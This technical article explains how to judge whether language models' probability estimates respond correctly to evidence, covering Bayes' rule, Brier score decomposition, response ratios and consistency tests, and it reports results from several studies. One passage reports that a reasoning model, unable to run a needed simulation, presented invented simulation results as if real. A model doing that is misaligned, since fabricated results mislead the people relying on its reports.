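# Sensitivity and traceability as requirements for trustworthy probability estimates from models

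## What must a model's probability do besides being calibrated?

A probability estimate is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely a claim is to be true. Weather services have published such estimates for decades. Large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained to predict the next word of a text, now also produce them for elections, sports matches and the results of laboratory experiments. The usual test is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a source is calibrated, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true.

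Calibration describes a whole collection of estimates. Someone who has to act on a single estimate usually also wants to know whether it would have been different if the evidence had been different (sensitivity) and which parts of the evidence produced it (traceability). We need Bayes' rule to state these two requirements exactly, because it determines how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

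### How far evidence should move a probability

In a hypothetical case, a buyer wants to know whether a shipment will arrive late. One in five past shipments on this route arrived late, so the prior, or the probability before any news, is 20%. Then an agent at the port reports a queue of waiting ships (Report A), and the carrier reports that the vessel left on time (Report B). Each report is an evidence item, meaning one separable piece of information.

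The strength of an item is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the item is if the claim is true as if it is false. If the port agent sends a report like A before 40% of late arrivals and 10% of punctual ones, the likelihood ratio of report A is 4. If the carrier sends a report like B before 30% of late arrivals and 60% of punctual ones, the ratio of report B is 0.5. An item with a ratio of 1 has no bearing on the claim.

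Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its opposite, or $p/(1-p)$. A prior of 20% means odds of 0.25, and each item multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

$$0.25 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

Odds of 0.5 correspond to a posterior probability of 33.3%. Report A alone raises the probability from 20% to 50%, and report B then lowers it to 33.3%. If the buyer reads report B first, the probability falls to 11.1%, and report A then raises it to the same 33.3%.

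Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum. In log-odds, the buyer starts at −1.39, adds 1.39 for report A, subtracts 0.69 for report B and finishes at −0.69. An item shifts the log-odds by the same amount wherever the reader started, but the shift in percentage points depends on the starting point. A ratio of 4 moves 20% to 50%, but it moves 90% only to 97.3%. The log-odds scale is therefore the clearest one for describing whether a probability moved "by the right amount". Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) use this scale in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*. They show models a series of real biological results and define the weight of each result as the change in the log-odds of the model's stated probability after it reads that result.

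The multiplication assumes that the items are independent given the claim, as *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting method built on this rule, states explicitly. Once we know whether the shipment will be late, seeing report A must tell us nothing more about whether report B will appear. News often breaks this condition, so how much an item should count depends on what the reader has already seen. If a second report merely repeats the port agent's bulletin and the buyer multiplies the odds by 4 again, the probability rises to 80% when it should have stayed at 50%.

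### What calibration measures, and what it leaves out

The standard overall grade for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between the forecasts $p_t$ and the outcomes $y_t$, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(y_t - p_t)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$. Forecasters therefore can't expect to improve their score by reporting a probability higher or lower than they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

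Suppose that rain falls on 30 of 100 days. A constant forecaster says 30% every day. It rains on 30% of those days, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier score is 0.21. A two-level forecaster says 10% on 50 of the days, of which 5 are wet, and 50% on the other 50, of which 25 are wet. These forecasts are also perfectly calibrated, and their Brier score is 0.17. Both forecasters do equally well on a calibration test, but only the two-level forecaster helps a builder choose a day to pour concrete.

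A predictor that ignores its observations and always reports the overall frequency satisfies the definition of calibration, as the lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) point out. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that on finite samples, under existing measures of calibration error, this predictor does at least as well as honest, informed prediction and can do strictly better. An informed forecaster sorts the cases into several groups, and in each small group the observed frequency differs slightly from the true one by chance, which adds to the measured error. A developer who picks models by calibration error alone therefore has some incentive to pick one that ignores the evidence.

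A decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates what the two rain forecasters share from what divides them. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, group the days by the forecast value $P_k$, and let $n_k$ be the number of days in a group, $o_k$ the number of wet ones among them and $\bar{o}$ the overall frequency of rain. Then $B = \text{REL} - \text{RES} + \text{UNC}$, where

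$$\text{REL} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k} - P_k\right)^2,\quad \text{RES} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k} - \bar{o}\right)^2,\quad \text{UNC} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o})$$

Reliability (REL) is the calibration error, so zero is best despite the name. Resolution (RES) measures how far the observed frequency in each group differs from the overall frequency, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty (UNC) depends only on the weather. Siegert explains the first two terms by replacing each forecast with the observed frequency of the event after that forecast. Reliability is how much this replacement lowers the score, and resolution is how much lower the corrected forecasts score than a constant forecast of the base rate.

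For example, a third forecaster could sort the days exactly as the two-level forecaster does but swap the two probabilities, giving 50% to the drier group and 10% to the wetter.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (30% daily) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Two-level (10% or 50%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Two-level, labels swapped | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

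The swapped forecasts score worst, but they contain just as much information as the unswapped ones. Anyone with a record of past days can correct them, which isn't possible with the constant forecasts. Zhu and Ebert, who specialize in checking weather forecasts, write that statistical correction can in principle always fix reliability but cannot add resolution. Resolution requires more information. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) formally defines when one forecaster is better informed than another and proves, for proper scores in general, that better information improves the resolution term.

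Current models show the same gap between calibration and resolution. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave four LLMs stored search results about open questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Once 144 of the questions had been settled, they compared the models' forecasts with the market prices. The average forecast of the four models was as well calibrated as the market and ranged as widely, but its resolution was only about half the market's, meaning that its variation corresponded less closely to what happened.

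Low resolution can result from missing evidence, so it doesn't show that the models handled the evidence they had badly. Traders could use information that was missing from the stored search results. Tao and colleagues used an LLM to diagnose the cases where the models trailed the market most, and it attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missed public information as to misreading. That ratio is a rough guide because the LLM had access to the outcomes when it made the diagnosis.

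A forecaster can also have good resolution but handle evidence poorly. The two-level forecaster might use only the calendar, giving 10% in the dry season and 50% in the wet one. Its forecast would then stay the same on a day when the barometric pressure dropped sharply. Igoe and colleagues report a related mismatch in a model they trained to judge biological hypotheses. It had the best Brier score of the models they compared, 0.177, but its probabilities moved more than twice as far on each new result as the outcomes justified.

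### Working definitions of sensitivity and traceability

The literature on language models has no agreed pair of names for the two missing requirements, so what follows are working definitions.

A reported probability is *sensitive* if it changes with relevant evidence, in the right direction and by the right amount, and is unaffected by irrelevant changes. In the shipping case, a sensitive model goes from 20% to 50% after report A and then to 33.3% after report B. It reaches the same 33.3% if the reports arrive in the opposite order, if someone paraphrases report A, or if the port agent attaches something irrelevant, such as the canteen menu. A model that jumps to 70% after report A moves in the right direction but too far.

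A question about the Panama Canal in Tao and colleagues' set is an example of failure. The claim was true only if more than 225 ships passed through in a week, and every model had read that the canal's caps allowed at most 226. Three of the four models still gave the claim a probability between 43% and 60%, while the market probability was 6%.

Sensitivity, which concerns how far a probability moves in response to evidence, cannot substitute for calibration, which concerns the probability's level, or vice versa. In the shipping case, a model that starts from a prior of 50% and applies both likelihood ratios correctly ends at 66.7%, twice the right figure, even though each step was the right size in log-odds.

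*Traceability* means that someone can follow a reported probability back to the evidence that produced it, in a way that a second person can check. The buyer's log-odds sum is traceable because it has a starting value, one entry per report and a total. A colleague can remove report B and get 50%, or argue that report A deserves a ratio of 2 and recalculate. Chen and colleagues describe similar audits, in which the user removes one item and recomputes the forecast. They contrast this with the common design in which an LLM reads all the evidence together and writes out a number. Users of such a system can read the model's stated rationale but can't isolate any single item's effect on the result.

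Sensitivity and traceability both have older meanings that can cause confusion. In medicine, a test's sensitivity is its true-positive rate, the share of ill people it flags. A test that flags everybody has a perfect true-positive rate, even though its result is the same for everyone. The chemists' union IUPAC, in its entry *sensitivity of a measuring system*, warns against confusing this diagnostic sense with an instrument's responsiveness.

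People who work with language models also complain of "sensitivity" when rewording a question changes the answer. Under the working definition, this unwanted dependence on wording is a failure of sensitivity rather than an excess of it. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, note that the exact wording of a claim sometimes affects the estimate. They also tested a rewording for which the correct change is known, by asking for the probability of a claim and then of its negation. The two answers should add up to 100%, but those from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, missed that total by more than 10 points for 59% of the claims.

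The two definitions most closely resemble those in metrology, the science of measurement. The field's official dictionary is the International Vocabulary of Metrology. Its publisher, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines the sensitivity of a measuring system as the change in the instrument's reading divided by the change in the quantity measured, and notes that this ratio can depend on where on the scale one measures. The parallel with percentages and log-odds is close. But buyers of instruments often want as much sensitivity as they can get, whereas a probability that changes too much is as faulty as one that changes too little.

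The dictionary's other entry, JCGM's *metrological traceability*, defines a measurement result as traceable if it can be related to a reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations". (Calibration here means comparing an instrument with a standard, not forecasts with frequencies.) A model's probability has to be traced to a body of evidence rather than to a reference, so the definition does not apply to it unchanged. The definition's fifth note, that traceability does not guarantee an absence of mistakes, still applies.

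### Why neither property implies the other

Suppose a model takes in the shipping reports and returns only a probability, without showing how it got there. It gives 20% with no reports, 50% with report A, and 33.3% with both reports, and it does equally well on thousands of other shipments, so its sensitivity is excellent. But a buyer who receives only the final 33.3% cannot tell whether it reflects two reports that had opposite effects, one mildly worrying report, or a prior of 33.3% and no reports.

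The buyer's firm might instead use a scorecard that adds points for route length, vessel age and the number of customs forms, then converts the total into a probability with a published table. Any clerk can inspect and reproduce each step. But the card has no line for port queues or departure time, so the relevant evidence in reports A and B doesn't change the probability.

Sensitivity and traceability are harder to separate when someone can rerun the sealed model as often as they like. They can withhold report B, see the probability change to 50%, and learn something about how the report affected the estimate. This is a form of tracing, but it requires access to the model and the original inputs, so a buyer who has only the number can't use it. The comparison is also less precise if the model gives slightly different numbers on repeated runs.

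### The probability of an event and confidence in an answer

Much of the research on calibration in language models concerns the chance that the model's own answer is correct, which is different from the probability of the event it was asked about. For example, a model's probability that a fair coin lands heads should be 50%, but its confidence in that answer should be close to 100%. More evidence that the coin is fair raises the confidence in the answer without changing the probability of heads.

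*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) studies confidence in a model's answers. It pairs each question with varying amounts of evidence, samples the model's answer many times for each pairing, and uses the share of correct answers as the target for a confidence estimate. This target changes with the evidence, so something like sensitivity applies to it as well. It also depends on the model, because the same documents may be enough for a model with broad training and too little for another. Freedman and Toni make a similar distinction between uncertainty intrinsic to a model and the probability of a state of the world. Sensitivity and traceability, as defined above, concern the latter.

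The two quantities are easy to confuse because researchers extract them with similar techniques. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, sort these techniques into three groups. Researchers can prompt the model for a percentage, repeat the same question many times and count how often each answer comes back, or ask whether a statement is true and read off the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". Counting is the riskiest of these for events. If the probability that the shipment arrives on time is 66.7%, a model may reasonably answer "on time" in all 100 runs, and the count would then wrongly suggest certainty.

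### Forward passes and scalar outputs

The techniques also differ in how much computation they use to produce a probability estimate. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. According to Keeling and Street, the network turns each input token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of blocks, each of which refines them using the surrounding tokens. A final layer converts the result into a probability for each possible next token. One run from input to output, with no intermediate text written, is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the system picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the network again, so a page of reasoning takes hundreds of passes.

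A model can produce a probability at several points in this process. It may write "33%" as text, either immediately or after a chain of reasoning. Engineers can also replace the last layer with one that returns a single number, as Igoe and colleagues did for the model with the best Brier score in their comparison. This number, called a scalar output, comes without reasons or a list of the items that mattered. An unmodified network computes probabilities for tokens in each pass, and the probability that a token comes next in a text is not necessarily the probability that an event will happen.

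## How is sensitivity to evidence measured?

Researchers test whether a probability is sensitive by changing what the model reads and comparing the change in its answer with the correct change. Sensitivity has four parts that they can test separately. The table gives a test of each part in the shipping case, where the prior is 20% and report A, about the queue at the port, has a likelihood ratio of 4.

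| Part | Test | Correct result | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Add report A | Rises from 20% | Falls to 15% |
| Size | Add report A | Rises to 50% | Rises to 35% |
| Indifference to irrelevant changes | Reword report A, or attach the canteen menu | Stays at 50% | Rises to 58% |
| Agreement between equivalent questions | After report A, ask for the probability of a late arrival, then of a punctual one | 50% and 50% | 50% and 65% |

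A model that answers 50% to every question passes the last two tests, so those tests mean little without the first two. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) combines both kinds of test by giving models paraphrased and reordered evidence, which should not change the probability, and evidence with omissions and contradictions, which should.

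The direction of an update is the easiest part to test because it only requires judging which side the evidence favours. Igoe and colleagues sort the results in their biology benchmark into supporting, refuting and inconclusive ones, then check whether a model's average update is positive, negative or close to zero, respectively. Nobody knows exactly how large each update should be, but experts ranked the types of result by relevance, so the researchers can check whether more relevant results produce larger updates.

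A model can update its estimate in the right direction but by ten times too much. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a marking scheme for models' medical answers, therefore gives only two points out of five to a model that recognises relevant evidence but substantially overreacts to it or underweights it.

### The size of a response

The natural measure of size is a response ratio, which divides the observed shift in log-odds by the shift that was due. The shift due is the logarithm of the item's likelihood ratio (LR):

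$$\text{response ratio} = \frac{\log\frac{p_\text{after}}{1-p_\text{after}} - \log\frac{p_\text{before}}{1-p_\text{before}}}{\log \text{LR}}$$

Suppose a model moves from 20% to 35% on report A. Its log-odds rise from −1.39 to −0.62, a shift of 0.77. The evidence called for a shift of 1.39, so the response ratio is 0.77/1.39, or about 0.55. A ratio of 1 means the model moved by the right amount, below 1 means it underreacted, above 1 means it overreacted, and a negative ratio means it moved in the wrong direction.

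Comparing shifts in percentage points can make an unbiased model look biased. From 20%, report A should add 30 points, but an equally strong report in the other direction, with a likelihood ratio of 0.25, should subtract only 14. A model that handles both perfectly would seem to react about twice as strongly to report A. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) faced this problem when it compared how models revise their estimates of a patient's risk after matched signs of worsening and improvement. In raw probabilities, worsening evidence produced larger revisions at all three strengths tested. The gap for weak evidence arose partly because the probabilities had more room to rise than to fall, but the gap for moderate and strong evidence remained after a correction for this.

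The response ratio also becomes unstable for weak items. If an item has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the shift due is 0.095, and a model whose answer goes from 20% to 21% through rounding has made 64% of that shift. For an item with no bearing on the claim, the shift due is zero and the ratio is undefined. Researchers therefore usually fit one slope through many items instead of averaging separate ratios.

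A single slope may not show whether a model's error comes from misjudging the new item of evidence or from failing to retain its prior. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) estimates the two effects separately in an experiment on people. Participants gave too much weight to informative signals, each of which should have shifted their log-odds by 0.41, and too little weight to their prior beliefs.

In the shipping case, suppose a model weights each report correctly but halves its prior log-odds whenever it receives new input. Report A moves its estimate from 20% to 66.7%, a response ratio of 1.5. If it receives report B instead, which has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, its estimate stays at exactly 20%. An observer would conclude that the model overreacts to port agents and doesn't respond to carriers, when its only error is halving the prior log-odds.

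### Finding the correct amount

The response ratio requires a known likelihood ratio, and real evidence seldom comes with one. One solution is to invent a world in which the researchers set all the probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) does this with ProteinWorld, a game about identifying an unknown protein. An LLM makes up names for eight classes of protein, their attributes and six possible experiments, and random probability distributions link them. The tested model reads the whole specification, a prior and the experimental results so far, then gives a probability for each class. Since the names and numbers are new, the model can't recall the answer from its training data.

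In the simple version of the game, a formula gives the exact posterior. The hard version has no such formula, so the researchers approximate the posterior by simulation. In both versions, they compute it from the experiments the model chose, so that a poor choice of experiment doesn't count as poor updating.

To compare the correct distribution $p$ with the model's distribution $q$, Filbry and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

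$$\text{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}$$

The divergence is zero when the model's probability matches the correct one. It grows very large when the model assigns almost no probability to a hypothesis that is still plausible, which is the reason for choosing this form. If the correct probability is 50%, an answer of 1% scores 1.61, while answers of 35% and 65% both score 0.047. The divergence measures how far off an answer is, but not whether the model moved too little or too much, so it can supplement the response ratio but not replace it.

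Artificial worlds provide the most reliable reference available, but they test only part of the task. ProteinWorld gives the model the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, whereas a model reading about a queue at a port has to estimate those probabilities itself. A perfect score in ProteinWorld is no evidence that it estimates them well.

Survey data and patient records make the evidence in the test more realistic. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) groups people in public health datasets by their recorded attributes and uses the share with a disease in each group as the correct probability. Every group contains at least 100 people, which is enough for a rough probability but gives only a loose estimate of how much one finding should count. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients without a certain finding have the disease, compared with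 50 of 100 patients with the finding. The finding then raises the log-odds of disease by 1.39, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.63 either way. A model that responded half as strongly would be just outside that margin. The frequencies also describe only one population, and a model that has learned from another may have good reason to answer differently.

When researchers know the outcomes but not the likelihood ratios, they can use the outcomes to check whether a model's updates are the right size. Igoe and colleagues collect a model's updates at every stage from no evidence to 16 results, which yields 13,056 forecasts per model. They group the updates by size and, among cases with similar starting probabilities, compare how often the hypotheses in each group turned out to be true. Updates that multiply the model's odds by 4 are the right size if the actual odds also rise fourfold.

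The summary statistic, β, is the slope of the actual change in log-odds against the model's change. β falls as the response ratio rises, so a β of 0.5 means the model's log-odds move twice as far as they should. Because β is an average, overreaction to one type of evidence can cancel underreaction to another.

The last approach needs no outside reference. Filbry and colleagues also test models on 20 Questions, a game in which a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. No table gives the probability of a "yes" for every animal and question, so the researchers ask the model for those likelihoods. They combine these likelihoods using Bayes' rule and compare the result with the probabilities the model gives after seeing the whole game.

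A mismatch shows that the model's answers contradict each other, but a match doesn't show that any of them are right. Suppose a model estimates that the port agent sends a report like A before 30% of late arrivals and 20% of punctual ones. These estimates give a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so the report should raise the model's probability of a late arrival from 20% to 27.3%. A model that makes this update is consistent with its own likelihoods, but its response is only 29% of the right size.

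The way researchers ask for likelihoods also matters. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a 2026 paper on forecasting systems, reports that a model asked directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio gave inflated answers that often had the wrong sign, and that scoring the evidence separately under each hypothesis worked better. An apparent failure to update consistently may therefore come from a poorly elicited likelihood.

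### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, take likelihoods from the probabilities that a model assigns to text, instead of asking the model for numbers. In their template example, the model computes how probable it is that "My favourite author is" continues with Jane Austen rather than Charles Dickens, both before and after a speaker mentions a taste for subtle irony. It also computes how probable the remark about irony is after the speaker has named each author. Each probability comes from a separate run of the model.

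For two candidate answers $c_1$ and $c_2$, a piece of evidence $x$, a preceding conversation $h$ and a category $k$, the expected and observed updates are

$$\Delta_\text{expected} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1,h,k)}{P(x \mid c_2,h,k)}$$

$$\Delta_\text{observed} = \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x,h,k)}{P(c_2 \mid x,h,k)} - \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid h,k)}{P(c_2 \mid h,k)}$$

If the remark about irony is four times as probable after Austen as after Dickens, the odds of Austen against Dickens should quadruple. Comparing two candidates at a time avoids having to list every author the speaker could have named. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over the whole dataset.

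GPT-4o wrote the material for ten categories that the researchers picked by hand. Each category has at least five candidate answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversations, for a total of 6,460 comparisons. Some pieces of evidence favour one candidate, some several and some none. The researchers tested models from five families. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each, with the smaller model's figure first. The gradient is the slope of the observed updates against the expected ones, and it should be 1.

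| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Gradient | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 1.67; 10.31 | 0.594; 0.688 | 0.295; 0.352 | 70.4%; 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24; 8.03 | 0.658; 0.739 | 0.381; 0.457 | 73.8%; 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09; 14.77 | 0.667; 0.743 | 0.390; 0.482 | 74.3%; 75.8% |
| GPT-2 | 0.14; 1.61 | 0.477; 0.595 | 0.351; 0.329 | 64.4%; 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21; 12.00 | 0.505; 0.681 | 0.340; 0.396 | 63.7%; 73.7% |

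Every model had a positive coefficient, and larger models generally scored higher. The BCC correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. It also rose significantly with scores on four of six standard capability benchmarks. The researchers could test the same model at different stages of training within the Pythia family, where they found a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

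Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because the obvious alternative, the average squared gap between expected and observed updates, gives uninformative models good scores. A model that assigns every word the same probability has expected and observed updates of zero, so its error is zero. They suspect that an earlier study's use of an error-based measure explains why it found no gain in Bayesian consistency between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

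A correlation ignores scale, so a model that always updated by exactly a third of the expected amount would have a BCC of 1. The gradient does measure scale, and it is below 0.5 for every model. This suggests that the models underreact relative to their own likelihoods, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The gradient was lowest for the least probable pieces of evidence, which Imran and colleagues take as a sign that the unlikely wording of their evidence plays a part. Random error in the expected updates would also lower the gradient.

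All of these were pre-trained models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The study tested no models that had undergone post-training, the further training companies usually do before release so that a model follows instructions or reasons at length. The study also assumes that the probability of a phrase is the model's degree of belief, which Imran and colleagues leave for others to check.

### Rewordings and equivalent questions

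Dixon illustrates why the probability of a phrase can be a poor measure of belief. A model asked about a patient might give "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a rewording that adds no information, it might give them 0.20 and 0.40. The two phrases mean the same thing, and their total is still 0.60, but someone who tracked only the first phrase would see a drop of 25 percentage points and conclude that the wording had changed the model's assessment. Dixon therefore groups phrases by meaning before he tests whether a rewording matters.

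The order of the evidence is also irrelevant, at least when the items are independent and the order carries no information. Igoe and colleagues test this by presenting the same results in different orders. They also test whether the shift from a supporting and a refuting result together equals the sum of the shifts from each alone, as it should for reports A and B in the shipping case.

Equivalent questions allow a stricter check, because the laws of probability determine how the answers must relate. Filbry and colleagues describe violations in terms of bets. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance to a shipment arriving late and a 50% chance to it arriving on time. If it buys a contract on each outcome at those prices, it pays 1.10 for a pair that returns 1 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

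The researchers look for three such violations in forecasts of real events. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability, and an event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it. For example, the chance that a ship is at least two days late can't exceed the chance that it is late at all.

There were far fewer violations when the questions were asked together in one chat than when they were asked in separate chats. In a single chat, a model can make its later answers fit its earlier ones, so separate chats are the harder test.

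Yamin and colleagues also use the law that the current probability must equal the average of the probabilities that could follow new evidence, weighted by how likely each is. In the shipping case, report A has a 16% chance of appearing and would raise the probability to 50%. If it doesn't appear, the probability falls to 14.3%. The weighted average is 20%, which is the prior. A researcher can ask a model for all four numbers and check whether they satisfy this law without knowing any of the correct values.

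A model that gives 20% in every case passes the check, even though report A has no effect on its estimate. Other tests of consistency have the same limit.

### Removing an item and asking again

Most of the tests described so far require specially prepared material. A removal test works on an ordinary forecast, because the tester only has to delete one piece of evidence, ask the model again and record the difference. In the shipping case, deleting report B should raise the estimate from 33.3% to 50%.

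Deleting an item can have side effects, though. The shortened prompt may be a kind the model rarely sees, such as a briefing that is introduced as having two reports but contains one. A remaining report may refer to the deleted one, and the items after the gap move to new positions. The model may also treat the gap as information, since a missing report from a carrier that always reports could suggest trouble. A change in the answer then combines the effect of losing the report's content with these side effects.

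One remedy is to replace the item with irrelevant text of similar length and compare the result with that of deleting it. If replacing report A with a canteen menu has the same effect as deleting it, the gap left by the deletion probably isn't responsible. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) uses a related design that compares a baseline with no evidence to versions with irrelevant, incomplete and conflicting evidence.

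The tester must also know how much the answer varies when the prompt stays the same. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce 33% on one run and 38% on the next. If the answers have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points, even when deleting the item has no effect. Averaging 25 runs of each version reduces this to about 1.4 points.

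Yamin and colleagues measure how much a model's probability estimates vary between repeated runs before they judge the effect of changing the prompt. They ask for each probability five times under a standard prompt and five times under one that describes how the answer will be scored. For three of their four models, estimates differed between the two prompts by about as much as they did between repeated runs of the standard prompt.

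### Separating real shifts from sampling noise

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar turn this comparison into a formal test in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025). They run the original and changed prompts many times each, then measure how similar the original answers are to one another and to the answers from the changed prompt. If the change had no effect, the two sets of similarities should look alike.

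To find out how large a gap chance alone would produce, they pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and measure the gap again. Repeating this $B$ times gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the change had no effect:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random splits with at least as large a gap}}{1 + B}$$

If 9 of 999 random splits match or exceed the observed gap, the p-value is 0.01. The method reuses the answers already collected, so it avoids more model runs, which are usually the most compute-intensive step. The observed gap separately measures the size of the effect.

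Distribution-based sensitivity analysis, described in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba et al., 2025), applies this approach to single words. The method replaces each token with several of its nearest neighbours, which are the tokens with the closest numerical representations. It samples answers for each replacement, compares them with the original answers and averages the results into a score and a p-value for each token. The tester can then highlight the words that affect the answer most, without access to the model's internals.

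The method was built for written answers and uses a second model to compare their meanings. When the answer is a probability, testers can compare the log-odds directly and avoid the second model's errors. Testing a 100-word prompt still takes 6,000 runs if each word has three replacements and each replacement is run 20 times. At the usual significance threshold of 5%, about five of 100 irrelevant words would appear to matter by chance, so testers need a stricter threshold.

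A high p-value is weak evidence of stability, since too few runs can miss a real shift. To show that the canteen menu doesn't affect a model's estimate, a tester needs enough runs to rule out any shift large enough to matter. A low p-value shows that the answer changed, but not that it should have. The nearest neighbour of "late" may be "delayed", which should not change the probability, or "early", which should change it a lot. The tester still has to work out whether the probability should have changed, and by how much.

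## Do current models' probabilities move with the evidence as they should?

Current models usually move their probabilities in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Some compute an almost exact posterior when the prompt specifies how reliable each piece of evidence is. They do worse when they have to answer immediately or judge the strength of the evidence themselves. Smaller models also give extra weight to a claim because the user believes it or because the same information appears twice.

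### Updates of the wrong size

Filbry and colleagues measured the size of updates in their two games, 20 Questions and ProteinWorld. They ran 40 rounds of each. A round of 20 Questions had 20 questions about one animal, and a round of ProteinWorld had six experiments on one protein. Five open-weight models played without reasoning, giving their probabilities immediately. The three newer ones, two versions of Gemma 4 and one of Qwen 3.6, also played with reasoning.

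Without reasoning, the probabilities of all five models were far from the correct posterior after only a few experiments. The researchers compared the models with an ideal player that updates by Bayes' rule and chooses its own experiments. In both games, this player ended a round with a probability on the true answer that was, on average, more than 30 percentage points higher than any model's. In 20 Questions, the weaker models ended with almost no probability on the right animal.

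In one ProteinWorld case, four proteins start at 25% each, and a single experiment rules out two of them. The correct posteriors for the remaining two are 96.7% and 3.3%, or odds of 29 to 1. Gemma 4 31B, answering without reasoning, gave them 64.3% and 35.7%, or odds of 1.8 to 1. Its response ratio between the two proteins was about 0.17. The model ranked the proteins correctly, so a test that checked only its top answer would have missed the error.

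With reasoning, the same model gave exactly 96.7% and 3.3%. All three newer models stayed close to the correct posterior throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal player's success. In 20 Questions, the model's updates stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods, which serve as the reference, for up to ten questions. The remaining errors in ProteinWorld were arithmetic slips and answers that ran out of space. The models also spent thousands of tokens rechecking results that were already right, which would require a lot of computation in a system that updates its probabilities often.

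Reasoning was not enough in the hard version of ProteinWorld, which calls for simulation instead of a formula. The table shows the probabilities that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 reasoning model, gave four proteins after two experiments.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, with an instruction not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36.0% | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% |
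| Glycorectin | 21.6% | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Luminase | 16.2% | 4.3% | 0% | 14.8% |
| Somatoplexin | 26.1% | 84.7% | 0% | 26.6% |

When it could only reason, the model correctly concluded that it needed a simulation. It couldn't run one, but it described the procedure and reported invented results. When told not to simulate, it replaced some of the varying quantities with their averages and wrongly ruled out two proteins. Later evidence can't correct such an error under Bayes' rule, because no likelihood ratio can raise odds of zero. Once the model could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came within 1.5 percentage points of every correct value.

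These results show that reasoning and code can fix calculation errors, but ProteinWorld doesn't test how well a model judges the strength of ordinary evidence. When models have to judge that strength themselves, some update too little and others too much. The small models that Imran and colleagues tested with the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient updated less than their own likelihoods implied, whereas the model that Igoe and colleagues trained on biological results updated more than twice as far as the outcomes justified. Scaling every model's updates by the same factor would therefore help some models and harm others.

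### Conflicting and irrelevant evidence

*From Evidence to Belief* tests how GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now old models, respond to false, mixed or irrelevant evidence. It measures their confidence in their own answers rather than the probability of an event. Each question comes with a supporting passage, which the researchers replace or alter. The table gives the average stated confidence and the share of correct answers on science exam questions.

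| Text supplied with the question | GPT-3.5 Turbo: confidence, accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1%, 67.0% | 92.5%, 73.0% |
| The supporting passage | 94.3%, 84.1% | 98.6%, 91.5% |
| A passage about another question | 71.4%, 53.0% | 86.1%, 70.0% |
| The passage with every sentence contradicted | 82.7%, 57.2% | 87.5%, 67.5% |
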